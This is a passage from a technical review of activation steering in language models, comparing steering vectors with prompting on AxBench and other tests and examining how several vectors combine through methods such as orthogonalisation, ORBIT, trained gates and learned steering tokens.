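AxBench compares one vector with a prompt the length of a short paragraph, written specifically for the test. The template for these prompts, which *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reproduces, calls for an instruction to include the concept even where it seems out of place, with examples if useful. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that its own version of the prompts averages 93 tokens and scores 1.079 on the larger Gemma model, close to the original result.

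AxBench is also a narrow test. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that it takes its concepts from autoencoder features, which are often very fine-grained, and samples its requests instead of designing them to test a particular concept. Steering a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about cooking is quite different from steering it to be concise, so a low score on the first task doesn't tell us much about the second.

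The low scores for sparse autoencoders depended partly on which features the researchers used. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the topic tags users gave their posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They removed features that seemed to have little influence on the output, kept the best matches among the rest, and tuned the strength for each one. In several forums, steering the 9-billion-parameter Gemma with these features came close to AxBench's LoRA scores.

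This improves on the original result, but the LoRA scores aren't directly comparable because they come from AxBench's concepts. Prompting still scored higher than steering, and its own score also rose with the new labels, so those labels may be easier for the model or the judge. The selected features steered better than random ones even with their old labels, which suggests that some of the gain came from picking features that steer well. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and see it as more useful for checking what a feature does than for products.

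Trained interventions have come closer still. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.867 for a trained "shift adapter" on the smaller Gemma model, against 0.914 for LoRA. Neither score is comparable with the table above, because the answers were half as long and each concept had its own test requests. LoRA's jump from about 0.64 shows how much these scores can depend on the protocol and the training.

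*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports the first result here in which steering scores higher than prompting on AxBench, at layer 20 of both Gemma models. Its method learns to reproduce the changes that a prompt makes to the activations, so it targets Δ directly. The steered answers scored higher because they included the concept more reliably, though in the smaller model they were noticeably less relevant. This suggests that much of the original gap came from how people found the vectors, and less of it from the limits of editing activations. But the method needs the prompt to learn its replacement, and a learned intervention can do more than add one fixed direction.

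### Instructions that a program can check

An instruction such as "answer in under 50 words" makes a cleaner test because a program can check the answer without a judge. Stolfo and colleagues (2025) built vectors for such instructions by averaging Δ, the difference in activations between the same request with and without the instruction. Their vectors could make a model follow an instruction that was missing from the prompt and improve compliance when the instruction was there.

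*Steer Like the LLM* also found the second result. Adding steering to a written instruction consistently raised accuracy over the instruction alone, although the text became less coherent in some models. For someone who can edit the prompt, steering is probably better used to reinforce a written instruction than to replace it.

### When the average points the wrong way

All of these scores are averages over requests, and a vector that works on average can still push some answers away from the goal. A small example shows why. Suppose that three pairs of prompts give the differences (3, 0), (3, 0) and (−3, 1.5). Their mean is

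v = (1, 0.5)

The vector v has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each of the first two differences but −0.60 with the third. On requests like the third, adding v would move the activation roughly opposite to the way the instruction would, and raising the strength would move it further in that wrong direction.

The spread of the individual differences should therefore predict how reliable a vector is. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* finds that steering is more reliable when the differences for individual training pairs point in similar directions, and when the activations with and without the behaviour are well separated along the vector. Checking both before steering takes little compute, since it needs only the activations that went into the average.

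Reliability also varies across models and layers. Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect of steering in some models, including phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Where steering did work, it usually worked at only one or a few layers. They can't tell whether the other models represent the behaviour non-linearly, lack it, or just need a better method for finding the vector. A written instruction doesn't require choosing a layer or a method for finding a vector, which is a large practical advantage.

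### Prompts as evidence, steering as a prior

Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering and prompting can produce similar behaviour because both change a model's belief in a concept, such as the assistant having a narcissistic persona. "Belief" here means the probability that the concept applies.

By Bayes' rule, the log odds that a concept applies, given a prompt, equal the prior log odds plus the log of a likelihood ratio. That ratio is how many times more likely the prompt is if the concept applies than if it doesn't. Each example of a narcissistic answer in the prompt adds some evidence, though later examples add less than earlier ones.

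Steering changes the first term. Suppose that the model reads the concept from its activation h with a linear formula, w · h plus a constant. Adding αd changes the result by α(w · d), which doesn't depend on the prompt. Putting the two together gives

log odds = b + aα + γNᵏ

Here b is the prior without steering, a is the effect of one unit of steering, γ is the strength of the evidence, and k is below 1 when the evidence has diminishing returns. A logistic curve turns the log odds into a probability:

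p = 1 / (1 + exp(−log odds))

The formula predicts that the effects of steering and examples add in log odds. With the invented values b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and k = 0.5, the log odds without steering or examples are −6, so the probability of a narcissistic answer is 0.2%. Steering at strength 1 raises it to 1.8%, and 16 examples alone raise it to 12%. Both together bring the log odds to −6 + 2 + 4 = 0, or a probability of 50%.

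In probabilities, this looks like a strong interaction of about 0.37, using the four-run formula for I. In log odds, the interaction is zero. A vector that seems useless without context can therefore have a large effect once the prompt has brought the model near the tipping point. The number of examples needed to reach 50% is

N* = (−(b + aα) / γ)^(1/k)

In the example, this is 36 without steering, 16 at steering strength 1 and 64 at strength −1. Bigelow and colleagues point out that this matters for safety because a small change in the prompt or the steering can suddenly bring out a harmful persona.

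They tested the formula on five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. After seeing 0 to 128 examples of answers that matched the persona, the model had to answer yes or no when asked whether a statement was something it would say. For each combination of example count and steering strength, they averaged the results over 100 random sets of examples. They fitted the four constants on some steering strengths and predicted the results for others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for tipping points. Results were similar for Qwen and Gemma models and for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. For personas that the models were already likely to adopt, such as an interest in science, the correlation was lower, at 0.87.

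This is good evidence that the two effects add over a useful range. But the formula failed beyond a strength of about 3 for some personas and 1.5 for others, and with very large vectors the answers drifted towards 50/50 even after many examples. The correlations also come from averages, which the formula fits better than individual prompts, so it could be nearly right on average while steering pushed a fair number of prompts the wrong way.

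The account suggests that a vector could plausibly replace "be friendly", because steering can make a concept more likely if the model already represents it. A vector is unlikely to replace the goose rule, which combines a trigger and a response in a new way, because the model may have no direction for that combination. However, the prompts in these experiments contained examples of behaviour, not written instructions, and each answer was a single yes or no. Bigelow and colleagues showed that a vector's effect adds to a prompt's, but they steered towards only one concept at a time, so they didn't test whether the effects of two vectors add together.

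## Do several steering vectors keep their effects when used together?

A request such as "be concise and friendly" needs two vectors. Adding both to an activation is easy, but the generated text may show only one of the two properties. A single vector works on some prompts but not others, so a pair can fail even when the vectors don't interfere with each other.

Early tests of plain addition gave mixed results. In 2024, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots summed several vectors, added the sum at one layer, and found this "largely unsuccessful". Scalena, Sarti and Nissim combined output language, safety and formality in one model the same year, but they edited attention heads in every layer and adjusted the strengths while the model wrote. Stolfo and colleagues, who built vectors for checkable instructions, combined two of them successfully by adding each at a different layer. Kang, Gurgurov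 and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, note that this was a side experiment with one model and a small set of prompts, and that none of the earlier studies traced success or failure to a cause. (The first author is not the Kang of the SPEX study.)

Their own September 2026 experiments suggest that simply adding the vectors can work if each is applied at the right layer and strength. The conclusions of a July 2026 study are more pessimistic.

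### Thirty-six writing styles

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing styles in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For each style, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote instructions to use or avoid it, along with everyday questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. The model to be steered answered the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the vector was the difference between the mean activations of the two sets of answers. The same model wrote both sets, which avoids the problem in AxBench of having different models write the two sets of examples.

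They then tuned each vector separately. At layers 16 and 20, they tried strengths from 1 to 5 and kept the setting that expressed the style most while the text still scored at least 75 out of 100 for coherence. GPT-4.1-mini scored both style and coherence. Many of the vectors are therefore probably close to the highest strength at which the text stays coherent, which leaves little room to add a second vector.

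Steering worked best for styles that shape the whole text. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and words in capitals were among the ten most effective styles in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format, question-and-answer format, tweets, third-person narration and conditional sentences were among the ten least effective in both. A steering vector pushes the same way at every position, but a rhyme matters mostly at the end of a line. How well other styles worked depended on the model. For example, emojis worked very well in Qwen, and onomatopoeia did in Llama.

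Many vectors also produced weaker styles on new tasks, especially in summaries. Subbiah and colleagues tuned them on short questions, then had the models summarise documents and write emails. Second-person narration and headers transferred poorly in both models, but tweet style became much stronger. Some of these shifts may come from the scoring, because the judge also changed from GPT-4.1-mini on a 100-point scale to GPT-4o on a five-point one.

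### Four ways to combine two vectors

The writing tasks come with sets of preferences that belong together, such as a children's book style with similes, ampersands and step-by-step structure. To apply several at once, Subbiah and colleagues compared four methods:

- Orthogonalised. Remove from the second vector the part that lies along the first, then add both: v₂⊥ = v₂ − (v₂ · v̂₁) v̂₁ and h' = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂⊥. Here v̂₁ is v₁ divided by its length.
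- Different layers. Add each vector at its own tuned layer: h' = h + α₁v₁ at the first layer and h' = h + α₂v₂ at the second. If both have the same tuned layer, the second moves down by one.
- Tuned mean. Average the two scaled vectors: h' = h + (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂) / 2.
- Unit norm. Scale all n vectors to length 1, average them and apply one shared strength at a fixed layer: h' = h + (α/n) Σ vₖ / ‖vₖ‖.

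The first method changes the earlier formality direction, w = (−1, 2), into (−0.7, 2.1), which is perpendicular to the kindness direction, (3, 1). When the two vectors have different tuned layers, the first and third methods both reduce to the second.

The table gives the results for pairs of styles on the questions used for tuning. "Styles" is the average score of the two styles, and "change" is the difference from using the same vectors alone.

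| Method | Qwen: styles | Change | Coherence | Llama: styles | Change | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 | −28.5 | 36.8 | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 | −29.9 | 47.9 | 52.3 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 | 46.2 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

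Single vectors scored about 75 on Qwen and 72 on Llama. When vectors were paired, every method scored lower, by 20 to 40 points on Qwen and 16 to 26 on Llama, so the pairs kept roughly half to three-quarters of the effect. The methods that kept the text coherent generally expressed the styles less. The exception is unit norm at layer 20 in Qwen, which had that model's highest style score and a coherence score just above the cutoff of 75. The choice of layer can therefore matter more than the formula used to combine the vectors.

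Some of these losses follow from the formulas. The tuned mean halves both vectors when they share a layer, so weaker styles are expected. For unit norm, Subbiah and colleagues set α to twice the average length of the steering vectors at that layer. With two vectors, each contributes half of α, the same as an average-length vector at strength 1. The search for tuned strengths went up to 5, so unit norm often makes the smaller edit, which could explain much of its better coherence. The first two methods apply the vectors at full strength, apart from what the projection removes, but they still lost 16 to 29 points.

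A lower style score can come from overlap or from interaction. Distinguishing these two causes for a pair of formal and humorous vectors requires the humour score under the formal vector alone, which Subbiah and colleagues don't report.

Style scores on the summaries and emails fell for every method as vectors were added. With four styles, most methods scored at or below zero on a scale from −2 to 2. The unit-norm outputs also became more coherent with more vectors, which again suggests that the edit was shrinking. The mean of n perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 1/√n, and each vector contributes 1/n. Going from one style to four therefore halves the total edit and leaves each style a quarter of its strength. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that α probably has to rise with the number of styles, which means retuning it for each number.

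### Dilution without overlap

Adding vectors at full strength avoids the losses from averaging, but later layers still dilute them. Each layer normalises an activation before using it, which rescales the activation to a standard length. An edit's effect therefore depends on its share of the total activation.

Suppose that the activation has a norm of 10, each edit has a norm of 8, and all of these vectors are perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, n edits bring the total norm to √(10² + n × 8²), so each edit's share is

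8 / √(100 + 64n)

Each edit's share is 0.62 when it is used alone, 0.53 with two edits and 0.42 with four. That is a drop of 15% with two and about a third with four, even though the edits don't overlap. Edits to separate tokens weaken in a similar way when they compete for attention.

The original activation's share also falls, from 0.78 with one edit to 0.66 with two and 0.53 with four. That activation carries what the model has computed about the question and the sentence so far, so its smaller share is a plausible reason why text becomes incoherent when several strong vectors are applied at once.

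Smaller edits avoid most of the dilution, but each one has a weaker effect. With a norm of 2 instead of 8, an edit's share falls only 5%, from 0.196 when it is used alone to 0.186 when four are used together. Normalisation alone can't account for the July results, because a 15% smaller share seems too small to explain the loss of a quarter to a half of a pair's effect. Later layers may also respond to the edits non-linearly, and incoherent text may score badly for style.

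### Combining a language with conciseness

Kang and colleagues used fewer attributes and larger models (Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen with 14 and 32 billion). Each of their language vectors is the mean activation for text in one of nine other languages, including German, Korean and Arabic, minus the mean for English text. For the conciseness vector, they added a request such as "Be concise" to each of 540 prompts and averaged Δ, the change in the activation, at the last position of the prompt.

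They scaled each vector to length 1 and tested it alone at four layers and five strengths. The language vector worked best in early layers and the conciseness vector nearer the middle. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 with strength 4 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with strength 6. They kept these settings when they combined the vectors.

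The test for language with conciseness used 70 English questions. Kang and colleagues scored the answers in three ways:

- Language: the share of answers that a language classifier assigned to the target language with a probability above 95%.
- Conciseness: the reduction in length, or 1 − (steered length / baseline length), with 0 for answers that didn't get shorter.
- Relevance: a rating of 0, 1 or 2 from Qwen3-8B, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

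The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, as in AxBench. The baseline was the same question followed by two short instructions, one naming the language and one asking for a brief answer.

The two vectors generally had lower average scores than the two instructions. The smallest Llama did worst, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen did best and scored high for most languages. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since this Qwen beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

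Combining language with a refusal-related attribute worked better. The combination beat prompting on average in all four models, and its results varied less between languages. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular.

Kang and colleagues averaged each of the three measures over all the answers before combining them, so the overall score can be well above zero even if no single answer shows every effect. Suppose half the answers are in German but long, and the other half are in English but 80% shorter. If all are relevant, the three measures are 0.5, 0.4 and 1, and their harmonic mean is 0.55. AxBench avoids this problem by combining each answer's ratings before averaging. The average style scores in the July study can hide the same problem.

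### Why the two studies differ

| | Subbiah and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 36 writing styles | Output language, conciseness and a refusal-related attribute |
| Models | Qwen 7B, Llama 8B | Llama 8B and 70B, Qwen 14B and 32B |
| Vectors at once | Up to four | Up to three |
| Where they add them | Layers 16 and 20, or neighbouring layers | Language early, the others near the middle |
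| Scoring | Language models judge style and coherence | Classifiers, a length count, and a language model for relevance |
| Comparison | Each vector's effect alone | A prompt asking for the same attributes |

The last row accounts for much of the apparent disagreement. The July study tests whether the vectors keep their effects when combined, and the September study tests whether the combination can replace a prompt. The second test depends on the quality of the prompt as well as on how much of their effect the vectors keep. On average, the combination of language and conciseness vectors didn't pass it. Prompting is also a weak baseline for any attribute that training makes a model resist, so the refusal-related success is less informative about ordinary instructions.

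The attributes also differ in difficulty. Output language shows in nearly every word and conciseness in the length of the whole answer, so both resemble the global styles that Subbiah and colleagues found easiest to steer. The two also don't compete much, since an answer can be short in any language. A sarcastic, rhyming screenplay is much more demanding because its sentences have to fit the tone, rhyme and format together.

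Tuning may also matter. Kang and colleagues chose among more layers and placed the vectors further apart, but they apparently used the same 70 questions to choose the settings and to test them. Subbiah and colleagues tried each setting on only five questions. Their different-layers method, the closest to the September design, produced some of their least coherent text. When addition serves only as a baseline, the setup is often even simpler. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026), for instance, all the vectors go into one layer with the same multiplier.

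The scoring probably doesn't consistently favour either side. A classifier can identify German more reliably than a language model can rate sarcasm, so the style scores are likely noisier. If the baseline answers were in English, the conciseness scores would also be too low for languages that the model splits into more tokens. The same bias would affect prompted answers, so it could explain some of the variation between languages but not the gap between steering and prompting.

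The smallest Llama model, which appears in both studies, did worst when language was combined with conciseness. On that model at least, separately tuned vectors didn't combine well in either study.

### Are perpendicular vectors enough?

Kang and colleagues conjecture that vectors combine well when they are close to perpendicular. The refusal-related vector was almost exactly perpendicular to the language vectors and combined well with them, while the conciseness vector overlapped slightly with them in the later layers and combined less reliably. Within each pairing, the languages that lost most from the combination also tended to have cosines further from zero, though there were exceptions. Kang and colleagues describe this as preliminary support for their conjecture.

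The evidence is weaker than it may seem from the number of languages, because there are only two kinds of pair and the vectors for different languages are far from independent. Their cosine similarities are about 0.6 to 1.0 in early layers, where language steering is applied. The slight overlap between language and conciseness vectors appears in late layers, but the vectors were added at early and middle layers. Each vector also came from its own layer, so the angle between two vectors from the same layer is not the angle between the two that were added.

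A more direct test is to make the vectors perpendicular and see whether the losses disappear. In the July study, pairs still lost 28.5 points on Qwen and 15.7 on Llama with this method, and the difference from the different-layers method was small compared with the uncertainty. The test is weaker than it looks because pairs with different tuned layers were never orthogonalised.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested this more thoroughly in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, mostly on the chat version of Llama-2-7B. One of their examples is a psychotherapy chatbot, which should be warm without being sycophantic (telling patients whatever they want to hear). Applied alone at strength −1, the sycophancy vector lowered sycophancy from 85% to 46%, but it also lowered warmth from 61.5% to 26.5%. The warmth vector alone raised warmth to 66%, but when both vectors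 were applied, warmth was 30%.

The two vectors' separate effects explain almost all of the drop in warmth, so there is little interference between them. Those effects, a fall of 35 points and a rise of 4.5, predict 31% warmth, and the four-run formula gives an interaction of only −1 point. The problem is that the vectors overlap, as the sycophancy vector contains a lot of warmth. Orthogonalising them to correct for this raised warmth to about 42% and left sycophancy at 51.5%, but the model was still less warm than with no steering.

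Steering vectors can alter each other's effects even when they are nearly perpendicular. Ogasawara and colleagues also combined a vector for seeking wealth with one for preferring short-term rewards, which have a cosine similarity of 0.028. Moving the wealth vector from strength −1 to 1 changed the model's wealth-seeking score by 1.93 when they subtracted the short-term vector, but by only 1.20, more than a third less, when they added it. The wealth-seeking score is the difference between the raw scores of two answers, so probabilities approaching 0 or 1 can't explain the drop.

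Their remedy also measures how much of each direction an activation already contains and sets those amounts to chosen values, whereas ordinary steering adds a fixed amount. With this method, the two ranges in the wealth example were 2.12 and 1.53, a smaller but still clear drop. For strongly overlapping pairs, it reduced one attribute's sensitivity to the other by about 45%. In the nearly perpendicular pair, setting the amounts without orthogonalising reduced sensitivity just as much, so orthogonality can't explain that improvement.

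Steering vectors for different styles can overlap enough to weaken or strengthen each other when added. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a small Llama model, the vectors for concise and expert tones have a cosine similarity of −0.45, while those for casual and empathetic tones have a cosine similarity of 0.46. If all the vectors have length 1, adding the first pair moves the activation by only 0.55 along each direction, compared with 1 for a single vector, while adding the second pair moves it by 1.46. The vectors can also differ in length by a factor of up to 2.8, so the longest may dominate an unscaled sum.

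It seems best to treat a small angle between vectors as a warning and a right angle as weak reassurance. Perpendicular vectors rule out one kind of side effect at the layer where they are added, but later layers can still dilute or combine the edits.

### Rotating instead of adding

One response to dilution is to keep the activation's length fixed. ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, works as follows:

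1. Collect the directions of all the wanted attributes and build one subspace that contains them.
2. At each token, measure which attributes the activation currently points against.
3. Add up the directions of those attributes, weighted by how strongly the activation opposes each one.
4. Rotate the part of the activation inside the subspace towards this sum, leaving its length and the rest of the activation unchanged.

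An optional extra step adds a small push if rotation alone has too little effect.

In the small Llama model, plain addition raised the average rating for conversational tones by 1.95 points out of 10 with one tone, 0.66 with two and 0.27 with three. ORBIT's gains were 2.31, 0.88 and 0.57. Its gains shrank much less on a set of personality traits, from 2.56 with one trait to 2.27 with two and 1.83 with three. The gains from addition on those traits were 1.26, 0.74 and 0.41.

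A rotation doesn't lengthen activations, but the attributes still have to share a fixed length. If two perpendicular attributes need equal correction, each gets 1/√2, or 71%, of what it would get alone. With four, each gets half. This may partly explain why ORBIT's gains also shrink as attributes are added.

### Training the vectors to cooperate

Other methods learn how to combine the edits. MAT-Steer, by Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, gives each attribute a vector θ and a gate, which decides how much of the vector to add at each token:

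h' = h + Σ Gₜ(h) θₜ, with Gₜ(h) = σ(wₜ · h + bₜ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training moves the edited activations of bad answers closer to those of good answers. Penalties keep the gates nearly closed on answers that are already good, limit how many vectors act on the same token, and push the vectors towards right angles with each other. After editing an activation, the method rescales it to its original length.

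Nguyen and colleagues report that their method, MAT-Steer, improves average accuracy by 3% over earlier methods on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and bias. A judge preferred its open-ended answers to those of the best rival steering method 55.82% of the time. The gains over no steering are larger, according to scores that Ogasawara and colleagues quote from Nguyen and colleagues: from 49.9% to 61.9% for truthfulness, from 48.1% to 57.6% for toxicity and from 51.8% to 60.3% for bias.

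Each of these question sets tests one attribute, so the results show that three vectors can be used together without ruining one another's effects. They don't show that a single answer can display several requested properties. The results have also been difficult to reproduce. Ogasawara and colleagues couldn't fully recreate the data split, and their unsteered model already scored 89% on toxicity. They used an instruction-trained version of Llama, which may explain some of the difference.

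K-Steering doesn't use fixed vectors at all. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, train a small neural network g to recognise all the attributes from an activation, then follow its gradient:

h' = h − α ∇L(g(h))

The loss L is low when the network gives high scores to the wanted attributes and low scores to the unwanted ones. Because the network is non-linear, the direction of the edit depends on the activation and on the whole set of attributes.

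To measure the effect, Oozeer and colleagues trained a second network to detect conversational tones at the model's last layer. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, K-Steering raised the probability of the wanted tones by 0.37 for one tone, 0.21 for two and 0.09 for three, so it lost most of its effect between one tone and three. Averaged steering vectors raised the probability by less, at 0.11, 0.13 and 0.04. Oozeer and colleagues say K-Steering beat averaged vectors in every case, but their table shows it did worse for two tones in Mistral, at 0.09 against 0.12.

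The detector has the same design as the network that supplies the gradients, which could favour K-Steering. Oozeer and colleagues therefore had a language model judge the 15 cases in which the detector measured the largest differences. The language model picked the same winner as the detector in 10 of them, but in only 2 of the 5 cases with three attributes. K-Steering did less well in later tests by Ghasemi and colleagues, who used it to steer tone in a small Llama model. It helped with one tone, but two or three others scored slightly lower than with no steering.

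*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) is the largest comparison so far and shares several authors with the September study. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues combined nine languages with 14 behaviours, such as humour, seriousness and formality, in nine models. They kept the steering vectors fixed and trained only the gates. A gate computes the steering strength from the current activation, α = w · h + b, separately for each layer and attribute. A negative strength moves the model away from the attribute.

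| Method | Average score for pairs | Trained for each pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 72.4 | No |
| Constant strengths | 49.6 | No |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 | No |
| Second gate trained with the first fixed | 78.3 | Yes |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 | Yes |
| ORBIT | 48.2 | No |
| K-Steering | 43.2 | No, one network for all attributes |

Separately trained gates beat prompting on single attributes in seven of the nine models. On pairs, they fell well behind prompting, and only gates trained in combination did better. The steering vectors had low cosine similarities, so this is further evidence that being perpendicular isn't enough for vectors to keep their effects when used together. The poor score for constant strengths should be treated with some caution, because Gurgurov and colleagues applied them at every layer, whereas the September study used one layer for each vector.

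Plain addition also damaged the models' general knowledge. On four standard tests, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 41.6% with a pair of constant-strength vectors and 63.9% with jointly trained gates. In one of these models, the two gates acted strongly together more often after joint training, and the share of cases in which they had opposite signs rose from 29% to 61%. The combination that works therefore often adds one vector and subtracts the other, and nobody could have predicted this from the vectors' separate effects.

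Jointly trained gates don't count as additive composition, because they need further training. They do show that two fixed directions can be enough to control two attributes if training sets how much of each to apply. Each combination needs its own training run, with example answers that show all of its attributes. For the 36 writing styles, covering every pair would take 630 runs, and covering every set of four would take 58,905.

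## Can a model learn to combine vectors placed in the prompt?

One could train a single, reusable way of combining steering vectors instead of training gates for every new combination. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) try this with vectors placed in the prompt. They train one vector for each instruction, then one more that goes between any two of them, like the word "and".

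### One token per instruction

Each steering token goes after the user's question. To train one for "answer in Spanish", Radevski and colleagues run the same frozen model in two roles, much as Dong and colleagues did for system prompts. The teacher reads a question followed by the written instruction, and the student reads the question followed by the steering token. Training adjusts only the steering token, to bring the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. It minimises

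L_distil = T² × KL(P_teacher(y | x, I_b) ‖ P_student(y | x, e_b))

Here x is the question, I_b the written instruction, e_b the steering token and y the answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(P_teacher / P_student) under the teacher's probabilities, so it is 0 when the two agree exactly. T is the temperature, set to 10, which divides the teacher's and student's scores before the softmax. A word that scores 5 points above another is normally 148 times as likely, but only 1.6 times as likely at this temperature. The student therefore has to match the teacher's probabilities for less likely words as well as for its first choice. The factor T² offsets the smaller gradients caused by the high temperature.

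Each token starts as the average embedding of the words in its instruction. Training uses 50,000 questions per instruction, with answers from a larger Qwen model and one of ten phrasings of the instruction chosen at random for each question. For single instructions, the trained tokens work about as well as text. Qwen3-8B complied 92.0% of the time with a steering token and 91.7% with the written instruction.

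### Training "and"

In the second stage, the steering tokens are also frozen, and only the vector for "and" is trained. For example, the teacher receives the question "Why can't penguins fly?" followed by "Answer in Spanish. Use 10 to 50 words." The student receives the same question followed by three vectors: the Spanish token, "and", and the token for 10 to 50 words. If the student produces good Spanish but gives too little probability to stopping where the teacher would, the loss is high near the end of the answer, and the gradient changes "and" to make stopping more likely. The next example may combine French with lower case. Because the same vector is used for every pair, it can store little that is specific to Spanish.

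A second loss term keeps "and" from turning into a copy of one of the instructions:

L_orth = Σ_b cos(e_and, e_b)²

L = L_distil + λ L_orth, with λ = 0.5

The sum runs over the steering tokens used in this stage, and it is smallest when "and" is perpendicular to all of them.

A program can check all 15 behaviours, which cover the answer's language, length in words, capitalisation and number of sentences. Four of them (German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences) have steering tokens but are not used to train "and". Unseen combinations are those that contain at least one of these four. Radevski and colleagues tested every combination, in every token order, on 1,000 new questions, and counted an answer as a success only if it satisfied all the constraints.

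### Results on new combinations

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-8B. The order gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst order of the same constraints, averaged over all combinations.

| Method | Unseen pairs | Unseen triples | Order gap, pairs | Order gap, triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens with the trained "and" | 76.9 | 59.5 | 5.3 | 25.5 |
| Written instructions | 71.8 | 54.0 | 7.8 | 18.1 |
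| Tokens side by side | 62.1 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 55.8 |
| Tokens with the ordinary word "and" | 66.4 | 47.1 | 12.9 | 40.7 |
| Trained "and" plus written instructions | 76.3 | 62.9 | 4.4 | 15.2 |
| Merged LoRA weights | 44.8 | 17.6 | – | – |
| LM-Steer | 13.4 | 2.1 | – | – |
| Summed steering vectors | 0.5 | 0.1 | – | – |

The trained "and" works on behaviours that were not in its training data, and on triples although it was trained only on pairs. Its score falls from 90.9% on seen pairs to 76.9% on unseen ones because the unseen pairs are harder. The score for written instructions, which don't use the trained "and", falls even more on the same pairs, from 90.7% to 71.8%. One of the harder pairs is German in title case, which clashes with the German rule of capitalising every noun.

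On the 11 behaviours used to train "and", a single steering token succeeds 94.7% of the time. If successes were independent, two tokens would both succeed in about 90% of answers (0.947²), and three in 85%. With the trained "and", the measured rates are 90.9% and 83.1%, close to these estimates. When the tokens are placed side by side without it, the rates fall to 81.3% and 59.6%. The estimates are rough because some questions make every constraint harder, but they suggest that combining tokens with "and" loses almost nothing.

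The trained "and" is still more sensitive to order than written instructions are when there are three constraints, and the problem gets much worse with four. Radevski and colleagues added a token that wraps the answer in JSON, a data format, and tested it on Qwen3-14B. The tokens scored 53.5%, against 64.4% for written instructions, and the order gap reached 60 points.

### How secure is the lead over instructions?

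The lead is smaller or absent on most other models, although it grows to 6.6 points for triples on Qwen3-14B. Each cell gives the result for unseen pairs, then for unseen triples.

| Model | Instructions | Tokens with "and" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2 / 61.4 | 75.2 / 68.0 | 78.3 / 69.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.9 / 55.6 | 69.1 / 60.7 | 69.2 / 58.0 |
| Llama 8B | 67.8 / 40.2 | 67.0 / 39.5 | 76.3 / 52.9 |
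| Llama 3B | 66.7 / 33.8 | 69.3 / 33.9 | 74.9 / 43.4 |
| OLMo 7B | 56.8 / 30.9 | 56.9 / 28.4 | 60.9 / 37.5 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.2 / 32.5 | 53.2 / 35.5 | 53.5 / 37.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.9 / 21.1 | 37.4 / 18.8 | 49.5 / 26.7 |

Instructions do slightly better than tokens on Llama 8B and Gemma, and on OLMo's triples, but tokens and instructions together beat instructions alone on every model. The combined prompt states each constraint twice, so some of the gain could come from repetition. Radevski and colleagues don't report results for a prompt that gives the instructions twice in different wording.

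The written instructions were also short and plain, and no one tried to find wordings that work well. On Qwen3-14B and Llama 8B, the tokens' largest gains come mostly from unseen combinations, particularly title case with a language or a length. Only four behaviours were held out, so a single behaviour that a model handles badly when instructed in words can account for a good part of the average. On Llama 8B, the tokens did worse than written instructions whenever the answer had to be 70 to 90 words long.

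The ablations, which remove or change parts of the method, give another reason for caution. On Qwen3-4B, Radevski and colleagues varied the weight of the perpendicularity term:

| λ | Unseen pairs | Unseen triples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6 | 59.8 |
| 0.25 | 65.0 | 53.4 |
| 0.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| 1 | 63.9 | 51.3 |

They conclude that the method isn't overly sensitive to λ. But there is no obvious reason for 0.25 to score worse than both 0 and 0.5, so much of the difference is probably variation between training runs. If so, scores can vary by several points from run to run, which is about as large as the tokens' lead over instructions on Qwen3-8B. At λ = 0.25 or 1, the tokens would have scored below instructions on this model. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

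How much the perpendicularity term helps depends on how "and" is initialised. On unseen pairs, the term adds about 2 points when "and" starts as a vector of zeros, but raises the score from 55.2% to 70.8% when "and" starts as the embedding of the word "and". Every variant with a trained "and" scored 93 to 95% on seen pairs, so a variant can learn the training pairs and still be poor at combining in general. Detecting this requires testing on held-out behaviours.

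### Why the steering baselines scored so low

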